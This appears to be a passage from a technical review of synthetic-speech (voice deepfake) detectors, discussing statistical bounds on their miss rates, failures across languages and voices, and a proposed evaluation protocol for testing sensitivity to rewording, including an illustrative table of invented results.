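The researchers estimate the average on the right from batches of clips, take the highest batch result and add a safety margin. They also calculate the small chance that the ceiling is too low. Before extra training, the ceilings for their detector ranged from 13.5% for Vosk to 52.4% for CosyVoice. After the detector had trained on some of each synthesiser's output, they ranged from 5.8% to 26.6%. The ceiling for F5-TTS fell from 40.2% to 23.2%.

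These ceilings can be far above the true miss rate. Suppose that a detector gives 99% of fakes a score of 0.01 and the other 1% a score of 0.99. Its true miss rate is 1%, but the lowest value the formula can give is

$$2\sqrt{0.99\times0.01}\approx0.20,$$

and with the usual safety margin the ceiling becomes 22%. A ceiling of 23.2% for F5-TTS is therefore compatible with a miss rate near 1%. Kushnir and colleagues acknowledge that a cautious ceiling can be hard to distinguish from a weak detector.

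Simply counting the mistakes would work better here. They used 200,000 clips for F5-TTS. If the clips are independent, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality says that the true miss rate is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 10^6}{2\times 200{,}000}}\approx0.006$$

above the observed one, except with a chance of one in a million. That is a margin of 0.6 percentage points.

Either method gives an average over ordinary texts and does not protect against an attacker who chooses the text. To cover rewording, an evaluator would have to sample many versions of each sentence. If an attacker can try 60 random versions of a sentence, and the evaluator wants at most a 5% chance that any of them gets through, the detector's miss rate for that sentence would have to be below about 0.09%. To be 99% sure of this, the evaluator would need to test about 5,400 versions without a single miss. Even this would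 not be a guarantee, because a search guided by the detector's scores would do better than random attempts.

### Other languages

The review of detection methods names language dependence as the main drawback of prosody-based detectors. HuLA's results support this for Spanish. On a collection of Latin American accents, its EER was 13.51%, worse than XLSR-SLS (11.58%) and HuLA without its first stage (8.83%). (The HuLA paper's text says HuLA performed best, but its table contradicts this.) HuLA's designers suspect it did worse on Spanish because it learned prosody only from English. On Mandarin, HuLA had the best EER, 32.50%, but it still misclassified about one clip in three.

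Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026), in *When Spoof Detectors Travel*, tested 11 detectors on synthetic speech in 66 languages. They set one threshold for each detector on existing benchmarks and never adjusted it. The same detector could reject nearly every fake in one language and almost none in another, even when the same synthesiser produced both. AASIST3, for example, caught almost all the Danish fakes made with the synthesiser Piper and almost none of the Welsh ones.

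In these contrasts, the voice usually changed along with the language, because the researchers used each synthesiser's default voice for each language. They therefore go too far in treating the contrasts as direct evidence that language itself affects detection. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, changing the voice alone was enough to turn a robust detector into a weak one.

A high detection rate in this test can also be misleading because the test included no real speech. AASIST3 caught 90% of the fakes on average across languages, but its EER on the benchmarks used to set the threshold was about 41%, meaning it also rejected about 41% of the real speakers in those benchmarks. Borodin and colleagues deliberately left out real speech because detectors might distinguish recordings from another source by their sound quality. They say a fair test needs real recordings with comparable speakers,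 texts and recording conditions.

### A test protocol for evaluators

An evaluator could combine the best parts of these studies in one experiment on sensitivity to wording.

1. Set the threshold first, on separate real and fake clips, and keep it fixed. A bank cannot choose a new threshold for each caller's wording, so an evaluator who adjusts it after the rewording will underestimate the problem.
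2. Write about 320 sentences. Give each one 20 reworded versions and one version with a surface change, such as a moved comma. People should check that the meaning survives, and nobody should choose versions by looking at the detector's scores.
3. Have eight people read each original sentence twice, three of its reworded versions once each, and the version with the surface change once. That is 15,360 recordings, or roughly five hours of speech per reader.
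4. Clone the same eight voices with several synthesisers, using a recording of a different sentence as the sample to imitate, as Müller and colleagues did. Every synthesiser should speak every version.
5. As a baseline, synthesise the unchanged sentence 20 times as well, and do the same with the surface change.
6. Check that the surface change has left the phonemes the same, and measure the pauses, durations and pitch of every clip.
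7. Report missed fakes and rejected real speakers separately for each kind of edit, voice and synthesiser.

Testing real and synthetic speech together matters because the same change can have opposite effects on the two error rates. Rubio and colleagues filtered out part of the frequency range in test clips and measured a weighted total of both kinds of error. For one detector, filtering only the fakes lowered this total by about a third, while filtering the real clips too raised it about 17-fold. An evaluator who edits only the fakes could similarly miss a serious weakness.

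Suppose that the experiment gives these invented results for one detector and one synthesiser:

| Text | Fakes accepted | Sentences with at least one fake accepted in 20 | Real readings rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3% | 18% | 4% |
| Surface change | 3% | 19% | 4% |
| Wording change | 8% | 45% | 1% |

An attacker who could try 20 rewordings would succeed with 45% of the sentences. Repeating the original 20 times would succeed with 18%, so rewording accounts for about 27 percentage points. Surface changes such as moving a comma made almost no difference.

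The last column shows that the detector also rejected fewer real readings of the reworded sentences. The new wording therefore made both real and synthetic speech more likely to pass as human, which points to linguistic bias. The measurements from the sixth step could show whether pauses or pitch also changed in the clips that got through.

Showing that a detector is not sensitive to wording requires an equivalence test, because failing to find a difference may only mean that the experiment was too small. Müller and colleagues decided beforehand that a difference of up to two percentage points would be negligible, and required the whole 99% confidence interval to lie inside that range. They also split the clips at random to see how much the results varied by chance. Even random halves with 1,280 real recordings each failed the test, so a smaller experiment could not have shown that two groups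 were equivalent.

Their calculation treats every recording as independent, although eight people read each sentence. If some sentences are harder for the detector, its results on the eight recordings of a sentence will tend to be correlated. With a moderate correlation of 0.2, the interval for real speech would widen from about ±1.2 to ±1.9 points, and the comparison of ordinary and fraudulent messages would no longer pass. The remedy is to record more sentences, since adding readers for the same sentences would help much less.
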